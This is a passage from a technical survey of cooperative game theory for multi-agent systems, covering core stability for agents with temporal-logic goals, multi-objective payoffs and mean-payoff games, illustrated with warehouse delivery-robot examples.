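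The constraints also changed who benefited. The first plan, which aimed to help the worst-off area, spread service widely across the suburbs. In one later round, six neighbouring areas on the North Shore could have done better by running their own buses, so the algorithm had to improve service for at least some of them. By the end, the quarter of riders with the best service had gained a great deal, and the worst-off area got less than under the first plan. The data came from one day of ride-hailing trips, whose users tend to be younger and richer than the average resident, so the simulation is a poor guide to Chicago's actual bus riders. It does illustrate how stability can leave the worst-off with less when nobody can make side payments, because a planner who cannot pay a powerful coalition to stay has to change the plan in its favour.

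## Agents whose goals are temporal-logic formulae

If each agent has a single goal that it either meets or misses, a stable agreement always exists, even when the agents cannot pay one another. Many software agents roughly fit this description, because their owners specify what they must achieve and give no credit for partial success. A single LTL formula can state such a goal.

Researchers first studied such agents in simpler settings. *Boolean Hedonic Games* (Aziz, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2015) mentions Boolean games, which date from 2001. In a Boolean game, each agent controls some true/false variables and wants a particular logical formula to come out true. Paul Dunne and co-authors adapted these games to cooperative play in 2008. In 2004, Michael Wooldridge and Dunne had already studied qualitative coalitional games, which describe a coalition by the sets of goals it can achieve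 together instead of by a number. *Parameterized Complexity of Problems in Coalitional Resource Games* (2011) continues their work on a later variant, in which achieving a goal uses up resources that the coalition's members must supply.

### Winners and losers

Gutierrez and colleagues extend the idea to games that run forever. Their model adds to a concurrent game an LTL goal γᵢ for each agent i and labels that show which propositions are true in each state. Any agreement produces a single run. The agents whose goals are true of that run are its winners, and the others are its losers.

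Each agent's strategy is a finite-state machine, a program with a fixed number of internal states that reads the state of the game in each round and chooses an action. The internal states can record, for example, which loading bay the agent served last. Gutierrez and colleagues note that agents with LTL goals never need a more powerful kind of strategy.

Under the alpha convention, a coalition blocks an agreement if two conditions hold:

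- every member of the coalition is a loser under the agreement;
- the coalition has a joint strategy that makes all its members winners, whatever the outsiders do.

The first condition holds because a winner cannot do any better, so it never gains by leaving.

### Why a stable agreement always exists

The proof starts with any agreement and lets coalitions block it one after another:

1. If no coalition can block the agreement, it is stable and the process ends.
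2. Otherwise, some coalition D₁ of losers has a joint strategy that guarantees all its members' goals. Its members adopt this strategy and keep to it from then on, while the other agents carry on as before.
3. If another coalition D₂ can block the new agreement, it also consists of losers. It therefore has no members in common with D₁, whose members are all winners now. The members of D₂ adopt their own guaranteeing strategy.
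4. The members of D₁ still win, because their strategy works whatever outsiders do, and D₂ consists of outsiders. For the same reason, the members of D₂ win whatever D₁ does.
5. Each further step adds at least one agent to the set of agents with guaranteed goals, and no agent ever leaves that set. With n agents, the process therefore ends after at most n steps, at an agreement that no coalition can block.

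Gutierrez and colleagues instead explain the ending by saying that the set of losers shrinks at each step, which is not always true. Suppose robots 1 and 2 can make their deliveries only while robot 3 stays out of the aisle, and robot 3 can make its own delivery by driving in, whatever the others do. When robot 3 drives in, the number of losers rises from one to two. Robots 1 and 2 had been winning only because robot 3 was idle, so their goals were not guaranteed. The theorem still holds, because its proof requires only that the set of agents with guaranteed goals grow.

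The same process can go on forever when payoffs have more than two levels. An agent with a yes/no goal has no reason to move a second time, but in the three-agent game with mean payoffs, an agent that rises from 0 to 1 by joining one partner can still rise to 2 by joining the other.

Aziz and colleagues prove a similar result for agents who divide into teams and care only about who is in their own team. Their procedure forms a team that satisfies all its members, sets it aside, and looks for another among the remaining agents. When there is none, the remaining agents work alone. The satisfied agents have no reason to leave their teams, and the others cannot form a team that would satisfy all its members.

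### Choosing partners

A small example shows how far this result can differ from that of the balancedness test. In the first round, each of three agents irreversibly names one of the others as its partner. If two agents name each other, both meet their goals permanently and the third agent's goal fails. Agent 1's goal is XG(p₁₂ ∨ p₁₃), where p₁₂ means that agents 1 and 2 are partners and p₁₃ means that agents 1 and 3 are. Of the eight combinations of choices, six contain exactly one mutual choice. In the other two, the choices form a cycle and nobody gets a partner.

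To apply the TU test, we count each goal met as one unit of money. A single agent is worth 0 and each pair is worth 2. All three agents together are worth only 2, because one agent's goal always goes unmet. Weights of ½ on the three pairs give a total of 3, which exceeds 2, so the test predicts no stable agreement.

But if agents 1 and 2 name each other, only agent 3 loses, so only agent 3, acting alone, could block the agreement. It cannot guarantee itself a partner, so the agreement is stable. The same is true of the other two pairings. If the choices form a cycle, all three agents lose and any pair can block by naming each other. The alpha-core therefore contains exactly the agreements with a mutual pairing.

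The TU test fails here because it assumes that agent 3 could pay one of the winners to switch partners. If goals were worth money, agent 3 could offer agent 1 half a unit to name agent 3 instead of agent 2, leaving agent 1 with 1.5 instead of 1 and agent 3 with 0.5 instead of 0. Agent 2 could then make a counteroffer, and any division of the 2 units could be upset by some such offer. Without transfers, agent 3 has nothing to offer agent 1, which already has everything it wants.

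Scarf's condition, which is sufficient but not necessary, also fails, because the payoff vector (1, 1, 1) is feasible for every pair but not for all three agents together. Billera's condition, which allows some members of a coalition to count for more than others, gives the right answer. We can give agents 1 and 2 all the power in their respective pairs with agent 3 and divide power equally in every other coalition. Every balanced family without N must then include agent 3 on its own, which limits agent 3's payoff to 0. The vectors to check are therefore at most (1, 1, 0), which the three agents can achieve.

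The conflict between the agents also depends on what their goals require. Suppose they could choose new partners in every round, and each wanted only to have a partner infinitely often. Agent 1's goal would then be GF(p₁₂ ∨ p₁₃). The three pairs could take turns, and all three agents would meet their goals. The group would be worth 3, equal to the weighted total for the pairs, so the game would also pass the TU test.

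### Agents who are indifferent

The theorem depends on the rule that every member of a blocking coalition must gain. The strict core is the set of agreements that survive under a weaker requirement, where a coalition can block if at least one member gains and none loses. When agents 1 and 2 are partners, agents 1 and 3 can then block by naming each other, because agent 3 gains and agent 1 is no worse off. The other pairings fail in the same way, so the strict core is empty.

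Aziz and colleagues find the same difference between the core and the strict core in their team games. In a version of their example, agents 1 and 3 each want to be in a pair with agent 2, who is happy in a pair with either. If agent 2 is paired with one of them, the other can take that agent's place without making agent 2 worse off, so no division into teams is in the strict core. *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games* (2015) proves that deciding whether such a game has a strict-core division is computationally hard, although a core-stable division always exists.

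So the theorem is reliable only if agents stay with an agreement when they have nothing to gain by leaving. Small changes to their preferences can remove the guarantee. If each agent in the partner example could spend even 0.01 on side payments, and cared about money but always put its goal first, the excluded agent could always persuade one of the partners to switch. An agent that likes to help others when it loses nothing by doing so might switch without any payment. Owners could prevent this by instructing their agents to keep an agreement whenever the agents are indifferent between staying and leaving.

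### Coalitions that can guarantee their goals

Gutierrez and colleagues call a coalition fulfilled if it has a joint strategy that meets all its members' goals whatever the outsiders do. The members of a fulfilled coalition may still all be losers under the current agreement, and in that case the coalition can block it. An agreement is therefore in the alpha-core if and only if every fulfilled coalition contains at least one winner.

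In the partner example, the fulfilled coalitions are the three pairs. If only one agent won, the other two could block the agreement, so every stable agreement has at least two winners. A member of a fulfilled coalition can still lose. For example, when agents 1 and 2 are partners, agents 1 and 3 form a fulfilled coalition in which only agent 1 wins.

For any fulfilled coalition, there is also a stable agreement in which all its members win. The proof is the same as before, except that the process starts with this coalition already playing its guaranteeing strategy, and no later step can harm its members. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which of several rival coalitions will win, and the outcome may depend on which one organises first.

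In *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games*, Enqvist and Goranko (2022) point out a link between games with yes/no goals and simple games, in which every coalition is worth either 0 or 1. The link is limited, because the simple games described earlier have an empty core unless some agent has a veto, while the partner example has stable agreements even though no agent belongs to every fulfilled coalition. Adding a member can also stop a coalition from being fulfilled, because it adds another goal to meet. In the partner example, each pair of agents is fulfilled, but all three together are not.

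### Describing the core in logic

A computer can search for stable agreements once we describe them in a suitable logic. The alternating-time temporal logic ATL\* extends LTL with an operator for what coalitions can achieve. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ means that coalition C has a joint strategy that makes ψ true whatever the other agents do. Agents 1 and 2 therefore form a fulfilled coalition exactly when ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩(γ₁ ∧ γ₂) is true in the start state.

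Gutierrez and colleagues use this operator to ask whether some agreement in the core has a given property φ, such as "the fire exit always stays clear". The answer is yes if there is a set W of agents for which two conditions hold:

- all the agents together can produce a run that satisfies φ and whose winners are exactly the members of W;
- for every non-empty coalition L of agents outside W, the formula ⟨⟨L⟩⟩(γⱼ for every j in L) is false.

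For three agents and W = {1, 2}, the two conditions together give

⟨⟨1,2,3⟩⟩(φ ∧ γ₁ ∧ γ₂ ∧ ¬γ₃) ∧ ¬⟨⟨3⟩⟩γ₃.

The full formula uses "or" to join one such expression for each possible set W. With ten agents, there are 1,024 possible sets of winners, and many require checks on hundreds of coalitions. Najib's version of the formula requires L to be non-empty, a condition that Gutierrez and colleagues leave out. Without it, the formula would always be false, because an empty coalition has no goals to miss and so counts as fulfilled.

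The same formula can show whether every agreement in the core has property φ, because this is true exactly when no agreement in the core has the property "not φ". An operator could use this to check that a warehouse will be safe whichever stable plan the agents choose. In the partner example, some but not all stable agreements meet agent 3's goal.

Najib points out that the formula cannot test a particular agreement because ATL\* cannot name one. To test an agreement, we follow its run to find the losers, then check whether any coalition of losers is fulfilled. He also explains that the formula does not carry over directly to mean payoffs, where a coalition must beat whatever the agreement gives its members. That target changes with the agreement, while a coalition of losers always has the same target, its members' goals.

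Gutierrez and colleagues show that the answer to a question about the core stays the same if we replace the model with one that matches it step by step, so that every joint choice of actions leads to states with the same labels in both. An engineer can therefore merge duplicate states before checking the core, but doing so can change the answer to a question about Nash equilibria. The tool MCMAS can check ATL\* formulae, although the worst-case running time grows extremely fast.

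The formula describes what coalitions could do instead of following the agreement, but a plan can also protect its members if someone breaks it. Enqvist and Goranko define a logic for plans in which each coalition's part is enough to guarantee that coalition's goal, whatever the others do. In one of their examples, agents 1 and 2 share one goal, and agents 1 and 3 share another. The system enters the same state whether agent 2 or agent 3 breaks the plan, and from there agent 1 can save only one of the two goals. It should save the one it shares with the agent that kept to the plan, but the state does not show which agent that was, so agent 1 needs a record of past actions. Strategies in Gutierrez and colleagues' model depend only on the sequence of states, which would not be enough here.

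### When outsiders protect their own goals

Under the alpha convention, outsiders may sacrifice their own goals to punish a coalition. The strong core, also due to Gutierrez and colleagues, limits this. A coalition C of losers can leave an agreement if it has a joint strategy with two properties:

- all members of C win if the outsiders carry on as agreed;
- if the outsiders respond in any other way that keeps every current winner a winner, all members of C still win.

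Any coalition that can block under the alpha convention can also leave in this sense, so every agreement in the strong core is also in the alpha-core.

In an example with two agents, each chooses a or b once. If both choose a, agent 1 wins. If agent 1 chooses a and agent 2 chooses b, agent 2 wins. If agent 1 chooses b, neither wins. The agreement that both choose a is in the alpha-core, because agent 2 can win only by switching to b, and agent 1 could respond with b so that neither wins. But once agent 2 chooses b, no response can keep agent 1 a winner, so agent 2 is free to leave and the agreement is not in the strong core.

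It is debatable whether agent 1's threat lacks credibility. If agent 2 has definitely chosen b, agent 1 has already lost, so it loses nothing more by punishing agent 2. The definition still rules out the punishment, so a coalition that does more damage to the current winners can face fewer threats. But the agents choose at the same time, and if agent 1 chooses b as a precaution and agent 2 does not leave, agent 1 has given up its own goal for nothing. The definition is therefore more convincing when outsiders cannot see a departure before they respond.

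With two agents, the strong core is never empty. To prove this, suppose every agreement had a loser who could leave. No agreement could then make both agents winners, because it would have no losers. If some agreement made only agent 1 a winner, agent 2 could leave and become the only winner. Agent 1 could then leave this new agreement and become the only winner again. But agent 1 could respond to agent 2's departure with the same move, which would make agent 2 lose and keep agent 1 a winner, so agent 2 could not have left. The same reasoning rules out agreements in which only agent 2 wins. Both agents must therefore lose under every agreement, but then neither can gain by leaving, which contradicts the assumption. Gutierrez and colleagues prove the same result for three agents with a longer analysis of cases.

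With four agents, the strong core can be empty. Gutierrez and colleagues found an example through a computer search of small games, and they remark that such a game would be hard to construct by hand. Each agent chooses 0 or 1 once, and exactly two agents win under every combination of choices. The table lists the choices of agents 1 to 4 in order, so 0111 means that agent 1 chooses 0 and the others choose 1.

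| Current winners | Choices with this result | Departure | Winners after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0000, 0001, 0100, 1100 | Agent 3 chooses 1 | 3, and either 1 or 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0010, 0011, 0110 | Agents 2 and 4 choose 1 | 2 and 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 0101, 1101, 1111 | Agent 2 chooses 0 | 2, and either 1 or 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 1001, 1010, 1011, 1110 | Agent 1 chooses 0 | 1, and either 2 or 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 0111 | Agent 1 chooses 1 | 1 and 4 |
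| 3 and 4 | 1000 | Agent 1 chooses 0 | 1 and 2 |

For example, agents 1 and 2 both win only if agent 3 chooses 0. Once agent 3 chooses 1, no response lets them both win, so under the definition they cannot punish this departure. The other departures work the same way, and all sixteen combinations are unstable.

Under the alpha convention, all sixteen agreements are stable, because no coalition can guarantee the goals of all its members and so none can block an agreement. Agents 1 and 3 come close. If they choose 0 and 1 respectively, both achieve their goals unless agents 2 and 4 both choose 1. Whether every agreement in this game is stable or none is therefore depends on the assumption about outsiders.

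Strong-core agreements are also harder to describe in logic. Gutierrez and colleagues could not find an ATL\* formula for them, and believe that none exists for games with several agents. They instead use Strategy Logic, which can refer to individual strategies and so compare a coalition's strategy with the responses to it.

### What the guarantee is worth

Gutierrez and colleagues describe a core that is never empty as highly desirable, because every game then has a stable plan that rational agents could follow. But a plan may be stable only because no coalition can guarantee anything better. The three-agent game with mean payoffs illustrates this if we record only whether each agent's average reaches a common threshold, and ignore how much it earns. States R, B and Y each pay the agents 2, 1 and 0 in some order, and the start state P pays each of them −1. The weighted total in the table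 again gives each pair of agents a weight of ½.

| Threshold | Goals a pair can guarantee | Goals all three can meet | Weighted total for the pairs | TU test | Outcomes in the alpha-core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | passes | R, B, Y |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | fails | R, B, Y |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | fails | R, B, Y, P |

With a threshold of 1, the game has the same structure as the partner example. Each pair can meet both its members' goals, leaving the third agent's goal unmet. With a threshold of 2, staying in P forever is stable even though no agent meets its goal. Agents 1 and 2 could force R, but this would meet only agent 1's goal, so agent 2 has no reason to help.

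The agents could avoid such a bad agreement without giving up stability. Moving from P to R adds a winner and harms nobody. In general, if an agreement is stable, so is any other that keeps all its winners and adds more, because every coalition of losers under the new agreement was also one under the old. Every game with yes/no goals therefore has a stable agreement in which no other agent can win unless a current winner loses. A mediator should look for one of these instead of accepting the first stable agreement it finds.

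Sometimes the agents cannot have both stability and as many winners as possible. In the aisle example, robots 1 and 2 both deliver if robot 3 stays out. But robot 3 can guarantee its own delivery by driving in, so it must win in every stable agreement, and then the other two lose. The result would be the same if robot 3 blocked a hundred robots, because they could not pay it to wait and its goal does not include their deliveries. Anyone who cared about the total number of deliveries would have to change the rules, for example by giving the operator control over access to the aisle.

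The guarantee can also be misleading if yes/no goals leave out something the agents care about. With a threshold of 1, agent 2 is a winner in R and has no reason to leave. But if it cares about its average payoff, it can join agent 3, force B and earn 2 instead of 1. The core of the original game is empty, but R looks stable when we record only whether each agent reaches the threshold. Before relying on the theorem, an operator should check that the agents are indifferent between all the runs that meet their goals. An agent that must deliver every parcel but also tries to save energy, for example, prefers the runs that use less energy.

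## Agents with several objectives at once

An agent that must deliver every parcel and also tries to save energy has two objectives, which a single number or goal can't describe. Owners may judge a robot by its speed, safety record and running cost. Each plan then gives the agent a payoff vector with one entry per objective, and two plans may be impossible to rank. If one plan is faster and the other safer, which is better depends on how much speed the owner would give up for safety.

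The balancedness test requires a single number, v(S), for the most that each coalition S can achieve. A coalition that can trade speed against safety instead has a set of efficient vectors, in which it cannot raise one entry without lowering another. It is also unclear whether being better off after leaving an agreement means gaining in every objective, gaining in one and losing in none, gaining in the most important one, or gaining on balance.

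Suppose three agents need aisle time and charging time, and can transfer hours of either to one another. An agent alone gets neither. Any two can jointly get 3 hours of each, and all three can jointly get 3 hours of aisle time and 6 of charging time. Whether they have a stable agreement depends on how they compare vectors of aisle and charging hours.

### Four ways to compare vectors

A weighted sum turns each vector back into a number. Let w be the weight on aisle time and 1 − w the weight on charging time. A pair is worth 3w + 3(1 − w) = 3 for any w, and N is worth 3w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 3w. Balanced weights of ½ on the three pairs give a total of 4.5, so the game passes the balancedness test if 4.5 ≤ 6 − 3w, or w ≤ ½. The agents therefore have a stable agreement only if charging time gets at least as much weight as aisle time.

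Weighted sums suit agents that maximise a single score combining several objectives, and the original test then applies unchanged. But its result depends on the weights, which the owners may never have considered, and all the agents must use the same ones. If agent 1 cares mostly about aisle time and agent 2 mostly about charging time, they can both gain by swapping hours, but no common unit measures their gains. The game then has non-transferable utility and needs the tests for that case.

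Under a componentwise comparison, which needs no weights, an agent prefers one vector to another only if it gains in at least one objective and loses in none. Suppose the three agents split everything equally, so that each has 1 hour of aisle time and 2 hours of charging time. Any two of them together hold (2, 4) and could leave with (3, 3). They would gain an hour of aisle time but lose an hour of charging time, so by this standard they have no reason to leave, and the equal split is stable. The comparison is weak because it doesn't distinguish an agent that would gladly make this exchange from one that would refuse it.

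Agents who can rank fewer outcomes have fewer reasons to leave, so the core never shrinks and may grow. Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Cooperative games with uncertainty*, report an example with random payoffs. A random payoff resembles a vector with one entry for each way events might turn out. In a model by Suijs, Borm and co-authors, each agent judges a random payoff by one of its quantiles, such as the median. A coalition's worth is the highest value that any member puts on any payoff available to the coalition, because the member most tolerant of risk can bear all of it. The Bondareva–Shapley condition again holds exactly when a stable agreement exists. If the agents instead use stochastic dominance, they rank one payoff above another only if it has at least as good a chance of exceeding every amount. The core then contains all the earlier stable agreements and possibly more.

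Strict priority, also called a lexicographic ordering, puts one objective first and uses the others only to break ties. It suits an owner who would not accept more accidents for any gain in speed. In the example, putting aisle time first makes the core empty, as in the majority vote, because any two agents can secure all 3 hours. If charging time comes first, the equal split is stable, because a pair that left would drop from 4 hours to 3. The drawback is that one second of charging time then outweighs any amount of aisle time. *Strong core and Pareto-optimality in the multiple partners matching problem* (Biró and Csáji, 2024) studies the core under lexicographic preferences for agents who can each have several partners.

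With thresholds, an agent is satisfied if it meets all its minimums, and it gains nothing from exceeding them. A stable agreement always exists when preferences are yes/no like this. For example, if each of three agents needs 1.5 hours of aisle time, two can have it while the third goes without, and neither of those two has a reason to leave. Thresholds are the right model for a legal limit or a fixed budget, but a poor one for running costs, where every saving counts.

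### Two cores for payoff vectors

Game theorists have studied componentwise comparison most closely for games in which every objective is transferable. *Core solutions in vector-valued games* (2002) gives each coalition a single vector and shows that two ways of ordering vectors lead to two different theories of the core. Fernández, Hinojosa and Puerto (2003), in *Set-valued TU-games*, let each coalition choose from a set of vectors. Their V(S) contains the totals that S can secure in each objective, or criterion, whereas in an NTU game V(S) lists a payoff for each member. An allocation X gives every agent an amount of every criterion, and these amounts must add up to a vector in V(N). If X(S) is the total vector that X gives to coalition S, the two cores are:

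- **Dominance core:** the allocations for which no coalition S has a vector in V(S) that is at least as large as X(S) in every criterion and larger in at least one.
- **Preference core:** the allocations for which X(S) is at least as large, in every criterion, as every vector in V(S), for every coalition S smaller than N.

The preference core always lies inside the dominance core. In one of the paper's examples, three agents can make two goods with any of three technologies, and together they make 5 units of the first good and 4 of the second. One allocation gives agents 1 and 2 a total of (2.5, 3). On their own they could make (3, 1), which is half a unit more of the first good but two units less of the second, so this allocation is in the dominance core but not in the preference core. Another allocation, which gives them (4, 2), is in both.

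The existence theorem for the dominance core gives the criteria positive weights that add up to 1. Each coalition's worth is then the highest weighted total it can secure, which defines an ordinary TU game. The dominance core is non-empty if, for at least one choice of weights, this game passes the Bondareva–Shapley test and N's worth in it is not zero.

The proof also produces an allocation. Take a stable division x of the weighted game and a vector z that gives N its highest weighted total. Agent i receives a fraction of every criterion in z equal to xᵢ divided by N's weighted worth. The weighted value of coalition S's share is then x(S), which is at least S's worth in the weighted game. If S could secure a vector that dominated its share, that vector's weighted value would exceed S's worth, which is impossible. In the aisle and charging example with w = ½, N is worth 4.5 and each agent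 receives 1.5, so the allocation is the equal split, with a third of both resources going to each agent.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose agents 1 and 2 can secure (3, 1), agents 1 and 3 can secure (1, 3), and agents 2 and 3 can secure (3, 3). All three together can secure (3, 3), and a single agent gets nothing. Giving each pair a weight of ½ yields a total of (3.5, 3.5), which exceeds the three agents' joint total in both criteria, so the test fails for every w. But if agent 1 gets nothing, agent 2 gets (1, 2) and agent 3 gets (2, 1), no coalition can gain in one criterion by leaving without losing in the other, so the allocation is in the dominance core.

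It would be unwise to rely on that agreement. If all three agents weighed the criteria equally, agents 1 and 2 would get a total of 3 from the agreement but could get 4 by leaving it together. The same is true of agents 1 and 3. An allocation in the dominance core is safe from coalitions that refuse a loss on any criterion, but it may not be safe from those that would accept a loss on one criterion for a gain on another.

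Fernández and colleagues prove that the preference core is non-empty if and only if there is a vector z in V(N) for which a set of ordinary TU games, one per criterion, all pass the Bondareva–Shapley test. In each game, a smaller coalition's worth is the most it could secure on that criterion if it ignored the others, and N's worth is z's entry for that criterion. In the aisle and charging example, the charging game passes because 4.5 is less than 6, but the aisle game fails because 4.5 is more than 3, so the preference core is empty.

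A single plan must pass the test for every criterion. In a production example from the same paper, agents 1 and 2 can together secure 16.75 of the first criterion and agent 3 can secure 8.25, so N needs 25, which is exactly the most it can produce. For the second criterion, the two coalitions can secure about 5.36 and 4, so N needs about 9.36, again exactly its maximum. But producing 25 of the first criterion leaves only 8.58 of the second, so no plan passes both tests. Fernández and colleagues correctly conclude that the preference core is empty, but they attribute this to the first criterion alone, which passes when N produces 25.

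Fernández and colleagues expect agents to accept only allocations in the preference core when it is non-empty, because nobody then has to compromise. Such an allocation is strongly stable, since it remains stable under any weights the agents share. An empty preference core, however, is weak evidence of instability. It may be empty because a coalition claims the best value on every criterion, even though it could not get all of them at once if it left.

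Some kinds of problem always have an allocation in the dominance core. In linear production games with several criteria, where agents pool resources, a dual price for each resource again gives a way to divide the output. *Multi-criteria minimum cost spanning tree games* (2003) studies users who share the cost of a network that connects them to a supplier. It extends Charles Bird's rule, under which each user pays for the first link on its path to the supplier, and shows that the extended rule gives allocations in the dominance core.

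### Objectives that a coalition cannot divide

*Cooperative Multicriteria Games with Public and Private Criteria*, by Voorneveld and van den Nouweland, distinguishes private criteria, which members of a coalition can divide, from public criteria, which have the same value for every member. In a warehouse, for example, charging time would be private and safety would be public.

The distinction can change the test's result. In the example, charging time could be replaced with a safety score that each member enjoys in full, 3 for a pair and 6 for all three agents. A pair is then worth 3w + 2 × 3(1 − w) = 6 − 3w, and N is worth 3w + 3 × 6(1 − w) = 18 − 15w. The test requires 1.5 × (6 − 3w) ≤ 18 − 15w, which holds up to w = 6/7 instead of ½. Leaving is now less attractive because each member of a departing pair loses 3 points of safety.

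### When the trade-off is only partly known

An operator may know roughly how agents weigh their objectives without knowing the exact weights. In *Soluciones Estables en Juegos Cooperativos bajo Incertidumbre*, Borrero Molina, Hinojosa Ramos and Mármol Conde study this problem for agents who divide a single good, when each coalition's worth depends on which of several scenarios occurs. Their motivating example is the cost of refuse collection in Seville, where a routing program produced several good routes and the cost of serving each district separately depended on which one the city would choose.

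With a single good, both cores reduce to ordinary cores, so each needs only one Bondareva–Shapley test. The preference core is the core of the game in which every coalition has its highest worth across the scenarios, and the dominance core uses the lowest worths instead. The paper adds a third concept, the common weighting core, which lies between the other two and contains the allocations that are stable under at least one set of probabilities shared by all coalitions.

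A two-agent example shows why the agents should share the same probabilities. They have 2 units to divide. Alone, agent 1 would get 2 in the first scenario and 0.5 in the second, and agent 2 would get the reverse. The equal split is in the dominance core because each agent would do worse alone in one of the scenarios. But agent 1 is willing to stay only if the first scenario has a probability of at most 1/3, and agent 2 only if that probability is at least 2/3. No shared probability satisfies both conditions, so the agreement holds only if each agent is pessimistic about how it would do alone.

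Partial information narrows the gap between the two extreme cores. Borrero Molina and colleagues allow any set of possible probabilities described by linear inequalities, and show that only the set's corner points need checking. In their three-agent example, agents 2 and 3 can secure between 0.4 and 0.7 of a total of 1. If the agents know only that the first scenario is at least as likely as the second, and the second at least as likely as the third, the pair's expected worth lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The most agent 1 can receive in the preference core then rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

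The same method works for aisle and charging time. Suppose an operator knows only that all three agents use the same weights, and that charging time matters to them at least as much as aisle time. Then w is between 0 and ½, and the operator needs to check only those two values. Under the equal split, a pair's holdings are worth 4 at w = 0 and 3 at w = ½, and the pair would get 3 by leaving in either case. The agreement is therefore stable for every weight in the range, so the operator doesn't need to know the exact weight.

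### Incomplete preferences without transfers

An agent that compares vectors entry by entry has incomplete preferences, because it can't rank every pair of outcomes. A stable agreement can still exist, even when payoffs can't be transferred and outsiders can respond. Atsushi Kajii showed in 1992 that Scarf's 1971 existence theorem for the alpha-core, which assumes continuous, quasi-concave payoffs, extends to preferences that may be incomplete or intransitive. In *Non-emptiness of the alpha-core*, Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis (2025) removed a technical restriction from Kajii's theorem for cases where an agent's choice involves infinitely many quantities, such as a plan for every future date.

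Their theorem requires three main things of the game:

- Each agent chooses from a convex set, and the joint choices open to each coalition form a compact, convex set that varies continuously.
- The game is balanced in the sense that if the coalitions in a balanced family each have a feasible plan, the weighted average of these plans is feasible for N.
- No outcome is an average of outcomes that an agent prefers to it, and a small enough change to two outcomes never reverses or removes a strict preference between them.

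Agents with several objectives can satisfy the last condition if every objective is continuous and quasi-concave and the agents leave an agreement only for a gain in all of them. The condition can fail if agents also leave for a gain in one objective with no loss in the others, because a tiny loss in another objective then removes the preference. Strict priority among objectives can violate it for the same reason. Like the earlier existence result for the alpha-core, the theorem does not cover discrete choices such as H or T.

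### Two temporal goals for each agent

The three-agent game shows how a second goal can remove the guarantee that holds when each agent has only one LTL goal. Each agent now has a parcel. Its first goal is for the parcel to arrive, and its second is for the parcel to arrive on time. The states R, B and Y are three delivery plans that the agents can't reverse. In each, one parcel arrives on time, another arrives late and the third never arrives. The labels r, b and y mark these states, so agent 1's goals are F(r ∨ y) and F r, agent 2's are F(r ∨ b) and F b, and agent 3's are F(b ∨ y) and F y. The payoffs are the same as in the original game, but an agent now gets 2 if it meets both goals, 1 if it meets only the first, and 0 if it meets neither.

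| Outcome | Agent 1 meets | Agent 2 meets | Agent 3 meets | Blocking move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | both | first | neither | 2 and 3 force B |
| B | neither | both | first | 1 and 3 force Y |
| Y | first | neither | both | 1 and 2 force R |
| P forever | neither | neither | neither | any pair forces its state |

Every outcome has a blocking coalition, so the alpha-core is empty. This holds even if agents compare outcomes only by inclusion, preferring one outcome to another only if it meets all the same goals and at least one more. Every member of a blocking pair in the table goes from neither goal to the first, from the first to both, or from neither to both, so no agent gives up one goal for another. The alpha-core is therefore also empty if agents compare outcomes by a weighted sum with positive weights, or by ranking the two goals in either order of priority.

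An agent with a single goal never leaves the coalition that secured it, but an agent with two goals may be only partly satisfied. When agents 1 and 2 force R, agent 2's parcel arrives late, and agent 3 can help agent 2 get it there on time. If agent 2 accepts, agent 1 loses both its goals, which it needed agent 2's cooperation to secure. Successive blocking coalitions then share members, and each new coalition undoes what the previous one guaranteed.

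The owners could restore the guarantee by combining each agent's goals into a single goal, such as having its parcel arrive, whether on time or late. As with the thresholds on mean payoffs, this describes the agents correctly only if they are indifferent to delay.

### Which goal comes first

Comparison by inclusion and comparison by strict priority can give different results when an agent's goals conflict. Suppose each agent now has two customers and can serve at most one. Agent 1 wants F y and F r, agent 2 wants F r and F b, and agent 3 wants F b and F y. In each of the states R, B and Y, two agents serve one customer each and the third serves none.

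If the agents compare outcomes by inclusion, all three states are stable. An agent that serves one customer cannot add the other, and it does not regard swapping them as an improvement. The agent with no customer cannot guarantee itself one by acting alone. Priorities can remove this stability. The core is empty if every agent puts its second goal first, because agent 1 then most wants R, agent 2 B and agent 3 Y, and the original cycle of blocking moves returns. The core is also empty if every agent puts its first goal first, because the moves then run the other way, from R to Y to B and back to R.

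If the agents do not all rank their goals in the same order, two of them share a favourite state, and those two are the pair that can force it. For example, if agent 1 ranks its second goal highest and agent 2 ranks its first goal highest, both want R most. Neither has a reason to leave R, and agent 3 cannot block it alone. An operator who sets the priorities for all three agents could therefore prevent the cycle by giving one agent the opposite order from the other two. This choice would also determine which agent is left without a customer.

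## Long-run average payoffs combined with temporal requirements

The people who run AI agents may want things that the agents do not pursue. Suppose each agent tries to maximize its mean payoff, while the operator also needs the joint plan to satisfy an LTL formula, such as "every robot keeps delivering" or "the fire exit is always clear". The operator then needs to know whether the agents have a stable plan and, if they do, whether stable plans meet the requirement.

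Gutierrez, Steeples and Wooldridge (2022) illustrate the problem in *Mean-Payoff Games with ω-Regular Specifications* with four delivery robots in a warehouse. A robot earns 1 for each parcel it drops off, and if two robots collide, both get −999 in every later round. The red and pink robots could deliver parcels while threatening to crash into the blue and yellow robots if they move. This is a Nash equilibrium, because blue and yellow are better off standing still. If red and pink already deliver as fast as they can, the plan is also in the alpha-core, because blue and yellow can't protect themselves from the threat and neither red nor pink would gain by joining them. The operator would prefer all four robots to keep delivering and to wait for one another at bottlenecks.

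The paper expresses such requirements in a simple language that describes only which states a run visits infinitely often. This suits mean payoffs, which also don't depend on any finite beginning of the run. But the language can't express "the fire exit always stays clear", which needs full LTL.

### Two agents and the role of memory

Gutierrez and colleagues proved that with mean payoffs, the core is always non-empty for one or two agents but can be empty for three. Their argument for two agents works only if the agents can reach the best payoffs exactly, which depends on how much memory their plans can use.

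A small game from Najib shows the difference memory makes. We can think of it as one robot with a dock, where it earns nothing, and a work area, where it earns 1 per round. In each round it can stay or switch, and it must return to the dock infinitely often. A plan without memory always does the same thing in the same place, so the robot has to alternate and averages ½. A plan with finite memory can count rounds. If the robot docks once every 100 rounds, it averages 0.99, and no plan with fewer than 50 internal states can match this. With unlimited memory, the robot can double the length of each working spell, so its visits to the dock become ever rarer and it averages exactly 1. A finite-memory plan can't achieve this because it eventually repeats itself, so the robot ends up docking at a fixed rate.

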